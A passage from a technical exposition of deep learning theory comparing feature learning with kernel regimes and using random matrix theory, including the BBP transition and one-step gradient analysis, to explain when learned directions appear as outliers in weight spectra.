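A network that finds β can need fewer examples than this count, because β has only d components and, once β is known, the remaining problem has one input variable. For a target that is a single neuron, σ(β·x), a network with one hidden neuron can learn it from about d log d examples, which is about 7,000 for d = 1,000. The error of the corresponding kernel method stays above a fixed level for any number of examples that grows as a power of d. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites these two results among the known cases in which a neural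 network can learn a target that the corresponding kernel method cannot. The comparison favors the network because its form matches the target exactly.

### The stripe model

In *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) studied a task that both regimes learn, but at different speeds. The inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates, and only the first one matters. The label is −1 if that coordinate lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and +1 otherwise, which makes the two labels equally common. The network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons. For the feature-learning regime they set α to one millionth, and for the kernel regime they froze the tangent kernel at its initial value.

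In both regimes the test error falls as a power of n, but the power differs:

| | Exponent | d = 5 | d = 10 | d very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regime | d/(3d − 2) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Feature learning | (2d − 1)/(3d − 2) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

With 10 inputs, training on a hundred times more data reduces the lazy network's error by a factor of about 5 and the feature-learning network's by a factor of about 23. To halve its error, the lazy network needs seven times as many examples, while the feature-learning network needs fewer than three times as many.

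The difference arises early in training. Because α is tiny, the output stays near zero for a long time, and while it does, every example pulls on the weights with the same strength. Each neuron then evolves independently, and its weights grow exponentially. The pull along the first coordinate is systematic because the labels depend on that coordinate. The labels are unrelated to the other coordinates, so the pulls of the n examples along each of those nearly cancel, leaving a remainder of relative size $1/\sqrt n$. The weights on the first coordinate end up larger than the others by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, or about 100 for 10,000 examples.

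Multiplying the weights on one coordinate by 100 has the same effect as dividing all the other coordinates of the data by 100. The same group had shown that if the uninformative coordinates shrink by a factor Λ, the error of a kernel method falls by a factor $\Lambda^{2(d-1)/(3d-2)}$. Setting Λ to $\sqrt n$ gives an extra factor of $n^{(d-1)/(3d-2)}$. Adding this exponent to the kernel's own gives

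$$\frac{d}{3d-2}+\frac{d-1}{3d-2}=\frac{2d-1}{3d-2},$$

which is the feature-learning exponent in the table.

This derivation assumes that the squeezing accounts for the whole advantage. To test this, Paccolat and colleagues shrank the uninformative coordinates by hand and trained in the kernel regime. The result closely matched the feature-learning network. The exponents come from scaling arguments rather than proofs, but simulations at d = 5 and d = 10 were consistent with them.

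The advantage of feature learning shrinks as the label depends on more input directions. If the label depends on at least two of the $d$ input directions and ignores the remaining $d_\perp$, the predicted exponent is $(d+d_\perp/2)/(3d-2)$. For $d = 10$, that is 0.5 when eight directions are irrelevant and 0.39 when two are. When every direction matters, it equals the kernel exponent, 0.36, because there are no irrelevant directions to compress. Simulations of a task with three inputs, in which the label depends on whether a point lies inside a cylinder, agreed with the predicted exponents of 0.5 with feature learning and 0.43 without.

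### Amplifying an eigenvalue

A kernel method quickly learns patterns that have large eigenvalues under its kernel, so a network can learn from less data by raising the eigenvalue of the pattern it needs. In the stripe model, the squeezing raises that eigenvalue. By the end of training, the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel carry much more information about the labels than they did at the start, and a kernel method that uses the final kernel performs better than one that uses the initial kernel. Paccolat and colleagues found the same changes in a 16-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST.

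*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) uses this idea to estimate how many examples a network needs. It considers networks trained for a long time with noise and weight decay, so that the final weights are a random draw that favours networks fitting the data. Before training, a random network is extremely unlikely to resemble the target. Each example can raise the odds of a network that does by only a limited factor, so the number of examples must be at least proportional to minus the logarithm of its initial probability. The paper estimates that probability by comparing the internal structures that would make a network resemble the target and taking the most probable one.

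Their main example is a network with two hidden layers, of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$, that learns a cubic polynomial of β·x. If both layers stay lazy, the last kernel depends on the inputs through powers of x·x′/d, and its eigenvalue for the target is of order $1/d^3$. Learning the target then takes on the order of $d^3$ examples, in line with the polynomial rule, or about a million for d = 100.

Now suppose that M neurons in the second hidden layer specialise, meaning that each responds mainly to β·x. The last kernel then gains a term of relative size $M/N_2$ for functions of β·x, and fitting the target costs about $N_2/M$ examples. Specialising is itself improbable, and it costs about d examples per neuron. The total is

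$$M d + \frac{N_2}{M},$$

which is smallest at $M=\sqrt{N_2/d}$. With d = 100 and $N_2$ = 400, two neurons should specialise. The eigenvalue rises from about one millionth to one two-hundredth, and the total falls from 1,000,000 to 400. These figures leave out constant factors, so only their rough sizes mean anything.

A small amount of feature learning in an early layer can make a complicated function much easier to learn in a later one. If one layer raises the eigenvalue of the linear feature β·x by a factor of D, the next layer's eigenvalue for the cube of that feature rises by about D³. With d = 100 and D = 10, the linear eigenvalue rises from 1/100 to 1/10 and the cubic one from one millionth to one thousandth.

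When Rubin and colleagues trained such networks with widths proportional to d, learning began at a number of examples proportional to d, as their estimate predicts. They also studied attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text. For an attention layer learning a cubic target, the estimated number of examples is proportional to the length of the text if the layer stays lazy and to its square root if the layer specialises, and the experiments matched the square-root estimate.

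By the same estimate, the penalty for specialising grows as $\sqrt{N_2 d}$, while the penalty for staying lazy does not depend on the width $N_2$, so the lazy solution has the lower penalty once $N_2$ exceeds $d^5$. For d = 100, that is ten billion neurons in one layer. This result holds for the standard scaling of the weights, under which networks approach the kernel regime as they widen.

The paper presents its rules for how features pass from layer to layer as heuristics. They describe networks whose noisy training has had time to settle, which can take very long, and the lower bound is uninformative when the noise goes to zero. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) instead derives exponents for a solvable model in which the kernel adapts to the data. These exponents depend only on the spectra of the initial kernel and of the target, and the model has no planted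 hidden direction.

### Why kernels can do well on images

All of these theoretical examples have inputs that vary equally in every direction, and real data do not. Ghorbani and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, set out to explain why kernel methods nearly match neural networks on some image tasks despite the lower bounds. In their model the label depends on $d_0$ of the d input directions, and the inputs also vary more along those directions, with r² times the variance of the rest. The polynomial rule still holds, but with d replaced by an effective dimension,

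$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\!\left(d_0,\; \frac{d}{r^2}\right).$$

A quadratic function of 1,024 input variables might depend on only 16 directions. If all directions vary equally, the effective dimension is 1,024, and a kernel needs on the order of a million examples to learn the function. If the 16 directions have 64 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension is 16 and a few hundred examples are enough. The kernel then does as well as one restricted to those 16 directions.

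Images resemble the second case. Most of their variation is in smooth, large-scale patterns (low spatial frequencies), and their labels depend mostly on those patterns too. A kernel that favours directions of large variance therefore favours the directions that are useful for predicting the labels.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared a trained network with 4,096 hidden neurons against its linearised versions and the corresponding infinite-width kernels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. All of them had similar accuracy on the original pictures. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, which spreads the variance over more directions without changing the part that determines the label. The kernel methods' accuracy fell quickly, while the trained network's fell much less.

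A second experiment replaced the smooth part of each image with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that only the fine detail carried information about the label. It tested fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Again the networks and their kernels started out close, and the kernels fell behind as more of each image was replaced.

These experiments support the idea that feature learning helps when the useful directions are not already the dominant ones. They also show that a kernel's good score on a standard image set depends as much on the images as on the kernel. The theory does not explain why, on artificial data, the trained network also got worse as the effective dimension rose, though less quickly than the kernel.

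### Which regime wins on real images

Chizat and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that feature learning should generally do better. They found lower test error away from the lazy regime both in a teacher-student task and for the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Geiger and colleagues, whose experiments established that the crossover depends on $\alpha\sqrt N$, compared the two regimes on more datasets and found a mixed picture. They used 10,000 training images each time and divided the classes into two groups:

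| Network | Data | Regime with lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, handwritten letters | Kernel |
| Fully connected, 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Kernel |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST reduced to its 10 main directions of variation | Feature learning, by a little |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
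| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear, with the best result at intermediate α |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it is built to detect local patterns wherever they occur. A fully connected network receives the pixels as a list and would have to learn from the data that neighbouring pixels are related.

Geiger and colleagues trained 20 copies of a fully connected network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, the averaged kernel-regime networks still beat the averaged feature-learning networks, so the kernel regime's lead does not depend on one particular random start. In each regime, the averaged prediction had nearly the same test error at every width, which means that wider networks do better mostly because their outputs vary less from one random start to the next.

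A comparison at a single n can miss how the gap changes with more data. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the group found that test error fell as $n^{-1/3}$ in the kernel regime and as $n^{-1/2}$ with feature learning, so ten times as much data divides the error by 2.2 in the kernel regime and by 3.2 with feature learning. The feature-learning network had the lower error at every n they tried, and the ratio between the two errors grew with n. On harder images, the error of a fixed kernel can fall very slowly. For simple kernels close to the NTK of a fully connected network, the review by Geiger and colleagues gives an exponent of about 0.4 on MNIST and only about 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Halving the error takes about six times as much data at an exponent of 0.4 and about a thousand times as much at 0.1.

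The gains from feature learning in these experiments seem to come almost entirely from the change in the kernel. Geiger and colleagues computed the trained network's tangent kernel, froze it and used it for kernel regression on the same data. This gave essentially the same test error as the network itself. Training thus appears to both build a kernel and fit the labels with it, so whether feature learning helps on a given task depends on whether the new kernel is better than the initial one.

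These networks are small by today's standards, and the grouping of the classes was arbitrary. According to the 2020 review, nobody knew why feature learning helped convolutional networks and hurt fully connected ones. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the same group, proposes an explanation based on what each architecture can learn to ignore. A shallow fully connected network can learn to ignore whole directions of its input, as in the stripe model. It does badly when it needs to ignore other kinds of variation, such as rotations of the input or slight deformations of the image. It can then overfit, and a kernel method, which learns no representation, may be the better choice.

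Small deformations are a natural test for image classifiers, because a slightly stretched picture of a dog still shows a dog. Petrini found that fully connected networks become more sensitive to such deformations as they train, while convolutional networks learn to ignore them. Among the image classifiers in Petrini's thesis, the less sensitive ones tended to be more accurate. Petrini also studied artificial data built in layers, where each part of an object can take several equivalent forms. Deep networks learned these equivalences one layer at a time, while shallow networks did not learn them.

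Newer experiments have not restored a simple rule that more feature learning means better generalisation. Results from Göring and colleagues and from Nam and colleagues count against such a rule. But when Zhou and colleagues tried switching to linearised training late on, the results favoured continued feature learning in standard image classifiers.

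## When does a learned direction show up in a weight matrix's spectrum?

We can use random matrix theory to calculate the range of singular values that random initial weights have, and how strong a learned signal must be to produce a singular value outside that range.

### The spectrum of pure noise

Let W0 have N rows and d columns of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation τ. When N and d are large, its singular values fill the interval between two edges,

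$$s_- = \tau\,\big|\sqrt N-\sqrt d\,\big|, \qquad s_+ = \tau\,\big(\sqrt N+\sqrt d\,\big),$$

and their density between the edges is

$$\rho(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+^2-s^2)(s^2-s_-^2)}}{\pi\,\tau^2 m\, s},$$

where m is the smaller of N and d. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. The continuous mass of values that it describes is the bulk. The law depends on the entries only through τ, so Gaussian and uniform initial weights give the same spectrum.

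For a square matrix with N = d = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, the edges are 0.01 × (100 − 100) = 0 and 0.01 × (100 + 100) = 2. The density simplifies to $\sqrt{4-s^2}/\pi$, a quarter of an ellipse that falls to zero at 2. Only about 1.3 percent of the singular values lie between 1.9 and 2.

For a matrix with 2,500 rows, 10,000 columns and the same τ, the edges are 0.01 × (100 − 50) = 0.5 and 0.01 × (100 + 50) = 1.5. The mean squared singular value is 1 for both this matrix and the square one, but the wide matrix's singular values lie closer together. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squares of the singular values, so their bulk runs from 0 to 4 for the square matrix and from 0.25 to 2.25 for the wide one.

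The law describes real networks well at initialisation and partly after training. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10. Before training, the spectrum of the second hidden layer matched the law without any fitting. After training, most singular values followed a slightly modified version of the law, but a few larger ones had appeared outside its range.

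These formulas become exact only as the matrix grows with the ratio of N to d held fixed. If N grows alone, the bulk shrinks towards a point. With 10,000 rows, 100 columns and τ = 0.01, it runs only from 0.9 to 1.1. Theories of training therefore often use the proportional limit, in which the number of examples n also grows in fixed proportion to N and d. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) use this limit to analyse a single gradient step in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. They argue that it matches practice better than theories that need the network's width to be much larger than the number of training examples.

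The largest singular value of a finite random matrix differs from the upper edge of the bulk by an amount that shrinks as $N^{-2/3}$. For a square matrix scaled so that its bulk ends at 2, the difference is typically a few hundredths at N = 100 and one or two thousandths at N = 10,000. A singular value of 2.1 in a large matrix therefore cannot plausibly be due to chance.

### Adding a signal

The simplest thing training could add is a single direction. Let

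$$W = W_0 + \theta\, u v^\top,$$

where u and v have length 1, W0 is a square random matrix whose bulk ends at 2, and θ is now one number, the strength of the signal. The added matrix has rank one: it responds only to the part of an input that lies along v, and always with an output along u. Without the noise, its only nonzero singular value would be θ.

With the noise, the outcome depends on whether θ exceeds 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that in the limit of large matrices the largest singular value of W is

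$$s_1 = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } \theta\le 1,\\[2pt] \theta+\dfrac1\theta & \text{if } \theta>1,\end{cases}$$

and that the matching singular vector $\tilde v$ has squared overlap

$$(\tilde v\cdot v)^2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \theta\le 1,\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac1{\theta^2} & \text{if } \theta>1\end{cases}$$

with the true direction v. A squared overlap of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Some values:

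| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (the edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

At θ = 0.9, the spectrum looks like noise, and the leading singular vector contains no trace of v. At θ = 2, an isolated singular value, or outlier, sits at 2.5, and its singular vector is 30 degrees away from v. Just above the threshold, the outlier is too close to the bulk to see in a small matrix. At θ = 1.1, it is 0.01 above the edge, less than the edge's random variation at N = 100.

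This change of behaviour is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it in a related problem in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). The problem is to estimate the covariance of N variables from a comparable number of samples, when the data vary more along one direction than along the others. With as many samples as variables, that direction shows up in the estimate only if its variance is more than twice that of the others. A signal of strength θ raises the variance along its direction from 1 to 1 + θ², so the threshold is again θ = 1. Baik and colleagues wrote that they had derived the critical value by calculation and did not yet have an intuitive reason for it.

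### Why there is a threshold

The largest singular value is the most that W stretches any vector of length 1. The noise hardly changes the length of a typical vector, but it stretches some directions in the 10,000-dimensional space by a factor of nearly 2. Since v is unrelated to the noise, the noise maps it to a vector of length about 1. The signal adds a vector of length θ nearly perpendicular to that one, so W stretches v by about $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$.

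For θ = 0.9, the matrix stretches the signal direction by a factor of 1.35. Noise stretches many unrelated directions more than that, so they determine the top of the spectrum. For θ = 2, the stretch is 2.24, which is larger than noise alone can produce in any direction.

This comparison puts the threshold at √3, about 1.73, which is too high because v is not the direction the matrix stretches most. Tilting v slightly towards inputs that the noise sends along u gives a larger stretch. This is why the singular value at θ = 2 is 2.5 rather than 2.24, and why signals between 1 and 1.73 produce outliers.

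An exact argument starts from the two equations that define a singular value s of W with singular vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$, namely $W\tilde v = s\tilde u$ and $W^\top\tilde u = s\tilde v$. If s lies above the bulk, one can solve these for the overlaps with the signal. In a large matrix, the terms that mix u and v through the noise average to zero, which leaves

$$u\cdot\tilde u = \theta\, g(s)\,(v\cdot\tilde v), \qquad v\cdot\tilde v = \theta\, g(s)\,(u\cdot\tilde u), \qquad g(s) = \frac1N\sum_{k}\frac{s}{s^2-s_k^2},$$

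where the $s_k$ are the singular values of the noise alone. Inserting one equation into the other shows that the overlaps can differ from zero only if

$$g(s) = \frac1\theta .$$

The function g is largest at the edge of the bulk and falls as s moves away from it. If the signal is so weak that 1/θ exceeds the value of g at the edge, the equation g(s) = 1/θ has no solution and there is no outlier. For the square matrix, $g(s) = (s-\sqrt{s^2-4})/2$, which equals 1 at the edge, s = 2. An outlier therefore appears only when θ exceeds 1, and solving for s puts it at θ + 1/θ.

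The threshold therefore depends on the shape of the noise spectrum near its edge. Few noise singular values lie close to 2, so the average g stays finite there. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold is positive if the density of noise singular values falls to zero as a power of the distance from the edge, as it does under the Marchenko-Pastur law. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) adds that when the density falls fast enough at the edge, the overlap with the signal jumps to a nonzero value at the threshold instead of rising smoothly from zero.

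A random orthogonal matrix, sometimes used for initial weights, has no threshold. All its singular values equal 1, so g is infinite at 1 and a signal of any strength θ produces an outlier at $(\theta+\sqrt{\theta^2+4})/2$, which is 1.05 for θ = 0.1. The same learned direction can therefore show up in the spectrum of one network but not another simply because the two started from different kinds of random weights.

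### Reading the strength of a signal from an outlier

The noise moves the signal's singular value up from θ to θ + 1/θ. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, attribute the shift to level repulsion, the tendency of a random matrix's singular values to keep apart. The signal's value lies above those of the noise, so the repulsion pushes it up. The shift is proportionally larger for weaker signals, at 25 percent of θ when θ = 2 and 1 percent when θ = 10.

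One can undo the shift. For the square matrix, an outlier at s comes from a signal of strength

$$\theta = \frac{s+\sqrt{s^2-4}}{2},$$

so an outlier at 2.5 points to a signal of 2. Staats and colleagues used the general version of this correction on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled. They deleted the small singular values of the weights and shrank the large ones to their estimated noise-free size, which improved test accuracy by up to 6 percent. It did not help a large pretrained network, VGG19, on its test images.

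The shape of the matrix changes the numbers. If W has N rows and d columns with N ≤ d, and τ is $1/\sqrt d$, write c = N/d. The threshold is then $c^{1/4}$, and above it the outlier sits at

$$s_1 = \frac{\sqrt{(1+\theta^2)(c+\theta^2)}}{\theta}.$$

For the matrix four times as wide as it is tall, c is 1/4 and the threshold is about 0.71. A signal of strength 0.9, which gives no outlier in the square matrix, now gives one at 1.54, just above the edge of 1.5. The output-side singular vector has a squared overlap of 0.47 with u, while the input-side singular vector has a squared overlap of only 0.28 with v. In the first layer of a network, the input side holds the feature, such as the direction β of a single-index target, so the direction of most interest is the harder of the two to estimate when d exceeds N.

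### How a tiny change in every weight can matter

Adding 0.0003 to every entry of the same square matrix, with N = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, changes each weight by 3 percent of its typical size. A histogram of the entries would look almost the same as before.

The added matrix has rank one because all its rows are equal. With u and v both equal to the vector whose entries are all 1/100, each entry of $\theta uv^\top$ is θ/10,000, so adding 0.0003 to every entry corresponds to θ = 3. The outlier is at 3.33, well outside the bulk. Even adding 0.0001 to every entry, 1 percent of the typical entry size, would reach the threshold.

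The change to each weight is small, but for an input along v, the changes to a neuron's 10,000 weights all contribute with the same sign, while the contributions from the random weights mostly cancel. A sum of N contributions with the same sign grows as N and a sum of N random ones grows as √N, so a relative change of about $1/\sqrt N$ per weight is enough to make the two sums comparable.

Two ways of measuring the size of a matrix give opposite impressions of this change. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, or the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Here they come to:

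| | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 100 | 2 |
| Adding 0.0003 to every entry | 3 | 3 |
| Adding 0.0003 with a random sign to each entry | 3 | 0.06 |

The coordinated change is 3 percent as large as the initial matrix in the Frobenius norm but 1.5 times as large in the spectral norm. Giving each weight's change a random sign leaves the Frobenius norm of the change at 3 but reduces its spectral norm to 0.06, and the edge of the bulk moves only from 2 to 2.001. The spectral norm is therefore the norm to compare with the threshold.

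### The spectral condition for feature learning

For a single training example, the gradient descent update to a layer's weights is the outer product of two vectors, the activations coming into the layer and the gradient of the loss at its outputs, so it has rank one. A batch update sums these terms, but *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* reports that the sum stays close to low rank. It measures the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm and roughly counts a matrix's dominant directions. In a hidden layer of 300 × 300 weights in networks given CIFAR-10 images, the stable rank of an update stayed below 10 even for large batches, while a random matrix of that size has a stable rank of about 75.

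The paper's condition says how large the weights and their updates must be for features to keep changing as the network widens. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, it requires

$$\lVert W\rVert \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert \Delta W\rVert \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

where the bars denote the spectral norm, ΔW is the change from one gradient step, and ∼ means that the two sides stay in proportion as the widths grow.

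If each activation is of order 1, a vector of $n_{\text{in}}$ activations has length about $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, and the layer must map it to a vector of length about $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$. For features to change by an amount comparable to their own size, the weight update must also map it to a vector of that length. The layer and the update must therefore each multiply the vector's length by about $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$.

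A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and it may stretch most vectors far less. The update stretches the incoming activations by its full spectral norm, because they are one of the two vectors that make up the update. The random initial weights stretch a typical vector by a fixed fraction of their spectral norm, which is one half for a square matrix.

Between hidden layers of equal width N, the condition requires the spectral norms of the initial weights and of the update to stay of order 1. Initial weights with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$ meet this requirement because their bulk ends at 2 at every width. The threshold that the update's largest singular value must exceed to produce an outlier also stays at 1. μP, the scaling that satisfies the condition, keeps the update's spectral norm from shrinking as N grows, while under the NTK parameterisation it shrinks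 to zero. Theory therefore expects outliers to be possible in the feature-learning regime and absent from very wide networks in the kernel regime.

The paper tests the difference on networks of widths from 16 to 4,096, trained until they fitted 200 pictures of airplanes and cars. Under μP, the spectral norm of the total weight change, relative to that of the initial weights, stayed about the same at every width. Under the NTK parameterisation, it fell with width $N$ as $1/\sqrt N$, or by a factor of 16 over that range. The relative change could shrink with width in the Frobenius norm even when it did not in the spectral norm. So the common statement that the weights of very wide networks hardly move can be true in the Frobenius norm even when the network learns features.

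The condition is about how the update scales with width, though, while an outlier depends on the update's actual size. An update of strength 0.5 at every width meets the condition and changes the features, but it produces no outlier. An update of strength $20/\sqrt N$ vanishes as $N \to \infty$, but at $N = 100$ it has strength 2 and produces an outlier at 2.5.

The threshold is also proportional to τ, the size of the initial weights, so a smaller initialization makes a learned direction easier to detect. In the semi-structured lazy regime of Dominé and colleagues, the layer whose weights reflect the task starts close to zero, so little noise obscures what it learns.

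### What the formulas assume

The BBP formulas require the number of signal directions to stay fixed as the matrix grows. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) show in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* that if the number grows in proportion to the matrix, the signal changes the shape of the bulk itself. A signal spread over all directions can also be impossible to detect in the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that perfectly copies a teacher with the same architecture and random weights, so the student's learned weights look like pure noise.

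The formulas also require the signal to be independent of the noise, but the directions that training adds depend on the initial weights W0, because backpropagation computes a hidden layer's gradient from activations and errors that have passed through those weights. Lauditi and colleagues point out that the standard theory therefore does not cover trained networks, and they develop a replacement that follows the outliers through training.

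As an extreme example of this dependence, suppose the signal is $0.5\,uv^\top$, where u and v are the leading singular vectors of W0. Adding it to W0 raises the largest singular value from 2 to 2.5, the same value an independent signal of strength 2 would produce. An independent signal of strength 0.5 would leave the spectrum unchanged.

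## What does a single gradient step do to the spectrum?

The first step of gradient descent very nearly provides the independent signal that the BBP formulas need. Ba and colleagues used this to calculate the outlier's position and direction after one step, and how much the step improves the network's predictions.

The network has one hidden layer and is trained in two stages. First, the hidden weights take one gradient step while the output weights stay at their random initial values. Then, with the hidden weights fixed, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) fits the output weights on n fresh examples. The inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates, and the hidden width N, the input dimension d and the sample size n grow to infinity at fixed ratios, which is called the proportional limit.

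### The first gradient is nearly rank one

It is convenient to absorb the factor $1/\sqrt d$ into the hidden weights, so that the network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where the entries of $w_j$ start with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$ and the $a_j$ with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$. The small output weights make this the mean-field scaling, under which the output starts close to zero. The gradient for $w_j$ contains another factor $1/\sqrt N$, which Ba and colleagues cancel by multiplying the learning rate η by $\sqrt N$. One step then moves neuron j by

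$$\Delta w_j=\eta\, a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The initial output $f(x_i)$ is negligible next to the label $y_i$, so it can go. The slope $\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)$ varies from one example to the next, but $w_j\cdot x_i$ behaves like a standard Gaussian number z, so the slope has the average value

$$\mu_1=\mathbb E[\sigma'(z)]=\mathbb E[z\,\sigma(z)].$$

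Replacing the slope by this average gives

$$\Delta W\approx \eta\,\mu_1\,a\,b^\top,\qquad b=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

Every neuron moves along the same vector b, by an amount proportional to its output weight. This vector is a simple estimate of the hidden direction β, and it works whenever the target has a linear part.

For each neuron, the part of the gradient that this approximation drops typically has a length of the same order as the part it keeps. But the dropped part points in a different direction for each neuron, so these contributions do not add up along any one input direction. Ba and colleagues proved that the spectral norm of the dropped part is about $1/\sqrt n$ times that of the whole gradient, up to logarithmic factors. The updated weights are therefore approximately the old random matrix plus a rank-one matrix. The BBP formulas apply because b comes from the data and a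 from a separate random draw, so neither depends on W0.

### Where the outlier lands

The vector a has length close to 1, so the strength of the signal depends on the length of b. On average, b equals $\mu_1^*\beta$, where $\mu_1^*$ is the size of the target's linear part. For a single-index target g(β·x), it is $\mathbb E[z\,g(z)]$. A finite sample adds a random error to each of the d coordinates, and these errors add a total of about $(d/n)\lVert f^*\rVert^2$ to the squared length of b, where $\lVert f^*\rVert^2$ is the average of the squared target. This gives two strengths:

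$$\theta_1=\eta\,\mu_1\sqrt{\mu_1^{*2}+\frac dn\lVert f^*\rVert^2},\qquad \theta_2=\eta\,\mu_1\,\mu_1^* .$$

θ1 is the strength of the whole signal, and θ2 is the strength of the part that lies along β. Ba and colleagues proved that if $\theta_1>(N/d)^{1/4}$, the largest singular value of the updated weights and its right singular vector $v_1$ satisfy

$$s_1=\frac{\sqrt{(1+\theta_1^2)(N/d+\theta_1^2)}}{\theta_1},\qquad (v_1\cdot\beta)^2=\frac{\theta_2^2}{\theta_1^2}\left(1-\frac{N/d+\theta_1^2}{\theta_1^2(1+\theta_1^2)}\right).$$

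Otherwise $s_1$ stays at the edge of the bulk, $1+\sqrt{N/d}$, and the overlap with β is zero. All the other singular values stay where they were.

The overlap is a product of two factors because the singular vector approximates b, which approximates β. The factor $\theta_2^2/\theta_1^2$ measures how well b matches β and depends only on the data. The factor in brackets measures how well the singular vector matches b, given the noise in W0.

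Take μ1 = 0.9, μ1* = 0.8, ‖f*‖ = 1, four times as many examples as input dimensions, and N = d. Then

$$\theta_1=0.9\,\eta\,\sqrt{0.64+0.25}\approx 0.85\,\eta .$$

With N = d, the threshold is 1 and the edge of the bulk is at 2. At η = 1, θ1 is 0.85, which is below the threshold, so there is no outlier. At η = 2, θ1 is 1.70, and there is an outlier at 1.70 + 1/1.70 = 2.29. The data factor is 0.64/0.89 = 0.72 and the noise factor is 1 − 1/1.70² = 0.65, so the squared overlap with β is their product, 0.47.

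Label noise also lengthens b, because b contains the noisy labels. The May 2022 version of Ba and colleagues' paper has only $\lVert f^*\rVert^2$ in its formula for θ1, although its labels include noise. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise variance to $\lVert f^*\rVert^2$, as the calculation above requires, because the error in b depends on the average squared label. With a noise variance of 1, the outlier in the example moves from 2.29 to 2.44, and the squared overlap falls from 0.47 to 0.41.

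So a larger outlier can mean a worse estimate of β. The amount of data has the same effect. At η = 2, with everything else as in the example and no label noise:

| n/d | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.27 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2.74 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 2.15 | 0.52 |

With few examples, most of b's length comes from sampling error, and the gradient step moves the weights along that error just as it moves them along β.

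In the extreme case, the target has no linear part (μ1* = 0). With the other numbers as before, a step of η = 3 gives θ1 = 1.35 and an outlier at 2.09 whose overlap with β is zero. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, simulated such a case with 20,000 neurons and the target $z^3-3z$, where z = β·x. One step produced a clear outlier with singular vector b, which was unrelated to β.

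### Better features that are still linear

Ba and colleagues then compared the network's test error before and after the step. With η of order one, meaning that it does not grow with N, they established a property called Gaussian equivalence. In the proportional limit, the test error stays the same if one replaces each activation by

$$\mu_1\,(w_j\cdot x)+\mu_2\,z_j,\qquad \mu_2^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]-\mu_1^2,$$

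where $z_j$ is fresh random noise. The nonlinear part of the activation function acts as noise and nothing else. A model with these features can only learn a linear function of the input. Other researchers had proved this for random weights, and Ba and colleagues extended it to trained ones, for odd activation functions such as tanh and any fixed number of steps of this size.

In the worked example, the target has total variance 1, and its linear part accounts for 0.64, so no linear model can get the test error below 0.36. The network with an outlier at 2.29 can't either, whatever the ridge penalty or the number of examples per input dimension. A kernel method with a rotation-invariant kernel has the same limit when n is proportional to d.

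To see why the step adds only a linear feature, consider what it does to one neuron. For a new input x, the neuron's input $h_j=w_j\cdot x$ shifts by

$$\delta_j=\eta\,\mu_1\,a_j\,(b\cdot x).$$

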